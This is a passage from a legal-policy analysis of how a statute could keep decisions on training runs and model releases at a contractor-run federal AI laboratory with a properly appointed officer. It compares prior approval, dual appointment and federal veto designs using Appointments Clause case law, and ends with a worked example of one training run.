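It also helps the defence that private companies train AI models as part of their ordinary business, whereas only governments make nuclear weapons. A court might therefore see less governmental power in approving a training run than in similar decisions at a weapons laboratory, even if the run was more dangerous.

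A federal AI laboratory would also be harder to supervise than a nuclear one. The federal government has overseen nuclear contractors since the 1940s, and DOE now has detailed rules for analysing what could go wrong at a facility. Nobody has an equally settled method for predicting what a new AI model will do. The government also struggles to hire people who could judge a contractor's plans. According to the federation, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for the great majority of government workers, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. An official without expert staff might approve whatever the contractor proposed.

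A federal AI laboratory would have a weaker argument from history than the nuclear laboratories have. Congress has supported the arrangement at the nuclear laboratories for eight decades. A new laboratory would have no such record, and its lawyers would have to argue that the practice extends to different work.

Because AI development moves quickly, the agency would also be under pressure to let the contractor's executive decide alone, which for releases is the arrangement most likely to make the executive an officer. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A federal review of that length would be unremarkable at a nuclear facility, but it could erase much of an AI laboratory's lead.

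## How could a statute leave the decision with a properly appointed officer?

Congress could let a contractor run a federal AI laboratory and still make an appointed official responsible for major training runs and releases. It could do so in at least three ways:

| Design | Who decides? | If the federal officer does nothing | Does the design depend on the contract argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A federal officer, after the contractor's executive makes a recommendation | The run or release cannot go ahead | No |
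| Dual appointment | The executive, whom a department head has also appointed an inferior officer | The decision stands | No |
| Federal veto | The executive, but a federal officer has a fixed time to reverse the decision before it takes effect | The decision takes effect | Yes, unless a department head also appoints the executive |

Requiring a federal officer's prior approval is the safest design, because the laboratory executive would have no binding power and a court would not need to decide whether a contractor can hold an office. But it works well only if the officer has the time and expertise to refuse.

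### What supervision requires

*Edmond* concerned judges on a Coast Guard appeals court, including two civilians whom the Secretary of Transportation had appointed. The Supreme Court agreed that the judges had significant authority but held that they were inferior officers because others supervised them. The department's general counsel set their rules of procedure and could remove them from the court without giving a reason. A higher military court could reverse their decisions, though it had only limited power to review their findings of fact. The Court thought it significant that the judges could not make a final decision for the United States "unless permitted to do so by other executive officers" (opinion as reproduced by FindLaw).

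That kind of permission was missing in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021). Arthrex accused a competitor, Smith & Nephew, of infringing its patent on a surgical device, and Smith & Nephew asked the Patent and Trademark Office to reconsider the patent. Three administrative patent judges found it invalid. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed them as inferior officers, but no Senate-confirmed official could reverse their ruling. Only their own board could rehear a case, and the office's Director had to cancel a patent if the board's ruling against it survived any appeal to the courts.

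The government replied that the Director could influence the result in other ways, such as choosing the judges for a case or adding more sympathetic ones for a rehearing. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this was the problem, not the solution, because if the Director got the result he wanted by rearranging the panel, nobody would know whom to blame for the decision. The Court held that the judges' unreviewable power was incompatible with their appointment as inferior officers.

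The lower court tried to fix the violation by making the patent judges easier to dismiss. The Supreme Court instead let the Director review their decisions. IPWatchdog's *In Arthrex Ruling, SCOTUS Says Director Review of Decisions* (2021) quotes the Court's explanation that this "better reflects the structure of supervision" in the patent office. The justices split 5–4 on whether there was a violation and 7–2 on the remedy, according to SCOTUSblog's *Justices Craft Their Own Remedy for Violation of Constitution's Appointments Clause* (2021). Arthrex did not get a new panel, because the judges' appointments were valid, and the Court sent the case back for the Acting Director to decide whether to rehear it.

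For an AI laboratory, this suggests that a superior officer needs power over the decision itself. Control over the contractor's budget or fee would be a poor substitute. So would DOE's power to have a director removed from the work, because removal would not reverse a release the director had already approved.

The Court limited *Arthrex* to adjudication, and approving a training run is not much like judging a patent dispute. Justice Thomas (2021), dissenting in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.*, asked whether a superior would now have to consent before a prosecutor could offer a plea deal or an FBI agent could use deadly force. A court might therefore accept looser supervision of a laboratory. But in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, which was not about adjudication, the Court again relied on a superior's power to block decisions. The health secretary had at least a year to stop each of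 the experts' recommendations before insurers had to follow it. Congress would therefore be wise to provide for review of the laboratory's decisions.

### Prior approval

Under prior approval, the executive's recommendation has no legal effect until a federal officer adopts it, so the design satisfies the Appointments Clause even under OLC's stricter 2007 test. It also satisfies the private nondelegation doctrine, because the officer can reject or change every proposal.

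The approving official would need a valid appointment. The contracting officers who manage DOE's laboratory contracts would be a poor choice, since approving the release of a government-owned frontier model probably requires an officer of the United States. Congress could give the decision to the Secretary, a Senate-confirmed under secretary, or an inferior officer whose approvals the Secretary can reverse.

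The early patent system shows what can go wrong when senior officials have to make technical decisions. In 1790 Congress put three members of George Washington's cabinet, including Thomas Jefferson, in charge of granting patents. Jefferson admitted that he lacked the time to study applications and had given "undue & uninformed opinions on rights often valuable". In 1793 Congress instead had the Secretary of State issue patents without examining their merits, and many of them were invalid. An official who approves AI training runs could likewise decide without enough knowledge or sign everything.

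Delay is the other serious drawback. Congress could reduce it by requiring approval only for the largest runs, or by letting the official approve several similar runs at once. A broad approval would save time but leave more of the important choices to the contractor.

Prior approval preserves much of the contractor's independence. The executive is still a company employee rather than a political appointee, and can give unwelcome technical advice. Congress could protect that advice by requiring the official to send it unaltered to the President and Congress, as the law already requires for the weapons laboratories' annual assessments.

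### A dual appointment

A dual appointment would let the executive decide quickly and lawfully. The company could propose a candidate, but the Secretary would have to make the appointment under a statute. In *Edmond*, a general law that let the Secretary of Transportation appoint the department's officers was enough to authorize the appointments. A statute naming the laboratory post would leave less room for dispute.

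Appointing the executive would not by itself solve the problem in *Arthrex*, where a department head had properly appointed the judges. The Secretary should also be able to review the executive's decisions and dismiss the executive from the federal post. The executive could then act at once and face review afterwards. This is an advantage for routine decisions, but review would be little help once the laboratory had published a model's weights.

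The executive would not necessarily have to leave the company, though ethics law is a bigger obstacle to staying than the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court's Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements* (2025) notes that the experts in *Braidwood* are volunteers, and the Supreme Court still treated them as validly appointed officers.

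A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, generally bars executive branch officers from taking part in a specific matter that affects their own finances or those of a company they work for. If the contractor's fee depended on the laboratory's performance, the executive would have a conflict over almost every major run. The conflict would be worse if the contractor also sold AI models, because releasing a free government model could hurt its business. The appointing official can waive the ban when the interest is too small to be likely to affect the officer's work, but that would be hard to justify here. Congress could write an exemption, but it would be lifting the ban where the conflict was obvious.

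Pay is easier to deal with. Under 18 U.S.C. § 209, a private company generally may not pay a federal officer for government work, and a federal salary would probably be far lower than what an AI company would pay an executive. But the ban does not apply to officers who serve without federal pay, so Congress could make the post unpaid and let the company keep paying the executive. A strong reason against this arrangement is that the executive's income would come entirely from a business with an interest in the decisions.

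A dual appointment also reduces the independence that contractors are meant to provide. A scientist who can lose a federal post for refusing to release a model is under more direct political pressure than one who only advises. The executive would have two employers with different interests and might not be able to satisfy both.

### A federal veto

A federal veto is faster than prior approval because the official acts only when there is a reason to object. It should satisfy even the Fifth Circuit's strict view of the private nondelegation doctrine, because the review comes before the decision takes effect. The FCC's 14-day window in *Consumers' Research* is a precedent for treating silence as consent.

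Giving the officer only a veto fits the Appointments Clause less well than requiring the officer's approval. The executive's decision would become binding without anyone else's agreement, and *Lucia* shows that someone whose decisions can be reviewed can still be an officer. Supervision would make the executive an inferior officer rather than a principal one, but an inferior officer also needs a constitutional appointment. The government would have to argue that the executive is not an officer because they work for a private company, or combine the veto with a dual appointment.

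The right waiting period would be hard to choose. The year available in *Braidwood* would be far too long for a frontier model, but two weeks might be too short for an understaffed office to find a problem. If the official let the deadline pass without acting, the public might struggle to tell whether the official had agreed with the decision or had never looked at it. Congress could require a signed statement of no objection before a release, but that would turn the veto into prior approval.

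### Who can dismiss the person who decides?

The President needs some way to dismiss officers who carry out the law badly. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the SEC could dismiss members of the accounting board only for serious failures, and the Court assumed that the President could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. A President unhappy with the board therefore could not dismiss its members or freely dismiss the commissioners who supervised them. The Court struck down the board members' protection, so that the SEC could dismiss them at will, and left the rest of the system in place.

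The Court went much further in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had allowed such protection for FTC commissioners. It held that the President must be able to remove at will those who use his executive power.

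After *Slaughter*, if an expert board that approves training runs uses executive power, Congress probably cannot stop the President from dismissing its members for blocking a release. The Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day, but it did so because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI board would have no comparable history. Congress could still require Senate confirmation, a quorum or a supermajority vote, each of which would make it harder for one faction to push a release through.

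The Court did not decide how far Congress can protect inferior officers from dismissal. Congress might therefore be able to give an executive with a dual appointment some job protection, but it would avoid a lawsuit by letting the Secretary dismiss the executive from the federal post at will.

Removing an executive from the federal post would not end the executive's job with the company, because DOE has authority over a contractor's employees only through the contract. It would be more awkward if the federal post depended on the company job, because the company could then end an officer's service by firing its own employee. Congress should keep the two positions legally separate and let the Secretary name a temporary replacement.

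Requiring a properly appointed officer's prior approval avoids most of these problems. The President can dismiss the officer who made the decision, and the executive, who only advised, remains an ordinary employee of the contractor.

### What Congress would have to put in the law

A statute based on prior approval could be fairly short. It would need five main provisions:

1. The laboratory may not start a run above a set amount of computation, or release the resulting model, without written approval from a Senate-confirmed under secretary. Silence counts as refusal.
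2. The Secretary can overrule the under secretary, and the President can dismiss either of them at will. If the under secretary's post is vacant, the Secretary decides.
3. The contractor must submit a plan that covers the model's purpose, computation, data, security and expected abilities. A major change to the plan needs a new approval.
4. The under secretary has a separate technical staff with direct access to the laboratory's test results, and can refuse a plan, attach conditions or stop a run.
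5. The under secretary must give written reasons and send them to Congress with the contractor's unaltered recommendation, keeping secret material in a classified annex.

The rule about vacancies would prevent a problem that arose after *Arthrex*. When the case came back, the patent office had no Senate-confirmed Director, so the Commissioner for Patents, whom the Senate had not confirmed, decided Arthrex's request for a rehearing and denied it. A federal appeals court accepted this in 2022, partly because the Director could have delegated the task. But the Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 ruling that an agency cannot delegate all of a vacant office's work to someone if doing so is indistinguishable from making that person the acting officer.

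### How one training run would be approved

Suppose the laboratory wants to train a model that finds flaws in software. The run would take 90 days and use 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in this imagined law.

The contractor's executive sends the under secretary a plan to train a new model. The under secretary's staff repeat some of the laboratory's tests on smaller models and conclude that the new model may become able to carry out cyberattacks before its training is half finished. After three weeks, the under secretary approves only the first half of the training run and requires the laboratory to keep the weights on computers with no internet connection. The executive chooses the start date and manages the work.

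The laboratory tests the model again on day 36, when the run is 40 percent complete. The approved computation will last nine more days, so the under secretary has time to decide before expensive chips sit idle. The model is better at cyberattacks than anyone predicted. The executive recommends continuing, but could stop the run without permission because stopping would not commit the government to anything. The under secretary agrees to continue on the condition that fewer employees have access to the weights.

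When training ends, the executive recommends publishing the weights so that any software company can use the model. The under secretary refuses and lets a few companies use it as a service. The executive thinks this is too cautious and says so in the recommendation that goes to Congress. If the model later causes harm, Congress and the public will know who approved the training run, on what advice and with what conditions.

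The example depends on the under secretary's staff being able to recognise a dangerous result and on the laboratory reporting it honestly. A statute can give the staff access and money, but it cannot guarantee that they will recognise the danger or that the laboratory will be honest.

### Can an officer approve a decision afterwards?

If someone without a valid appointment approves a run, a proper officer may be able to adopt the decision later, which lawyers call ratification. Ratification works better for appointments and general rules than for actions that nobody can undo.

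In *Edmond*, for example, the Department of Transportation's general counsel had assigned two civilian judges to the Coast Guard court, although he had no power to appoint officers. In January 1993 the Secretary of Transportation issued a memorandum "adopting" the assignments as his own appointments. The Supreme Court upheld convictions that the judges had affirmed after that date. The defendant in *Ryder*, whose case the judges had decided before the memorandum, was entitled to a new hearing.

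An officer can also sometimes ratify a past decision. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's director was unconstitutionally protected from dismissal. A director whom the President could remove at will then ratified part of an earlier rule on payday lending, and a federal court in Texas accepted the ratification in 2021. The defect in that case concerned removal rather than appointment, but the principle is similar because someone accountable to the President had considered the rule and adopted it.

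The person who ratifies a decision must have the power to make it. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the Federal Election Commission asked the Supreme Court to hear a case without the necessary permission from the Solicitor General, the government's chief lawyer in that court. His permission came too late because he gave it after the filing deadline, when he could no longer have filed the request himself. Congress can also rule out ratification. Under the Vacancies Act, which governs temporary service in Senate-confirmed posts, an agency may not ratify certain acts by someone who was serving unlawfully, according to the Congressional Research Service.

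Ratification also could not cure a violation of the private nondelegation doctrine if the defect was in the statute itself.

Ratification could be useful while a training run is still under way, since an officer could review the plan and stop the run if it was unsafe. After the run finished, the officer would be under pressure to approve it because the government would already have spent the money. If the laboratory had already published the model's weights, the officer could perhaps make the release lawful but could no longer prevent it.
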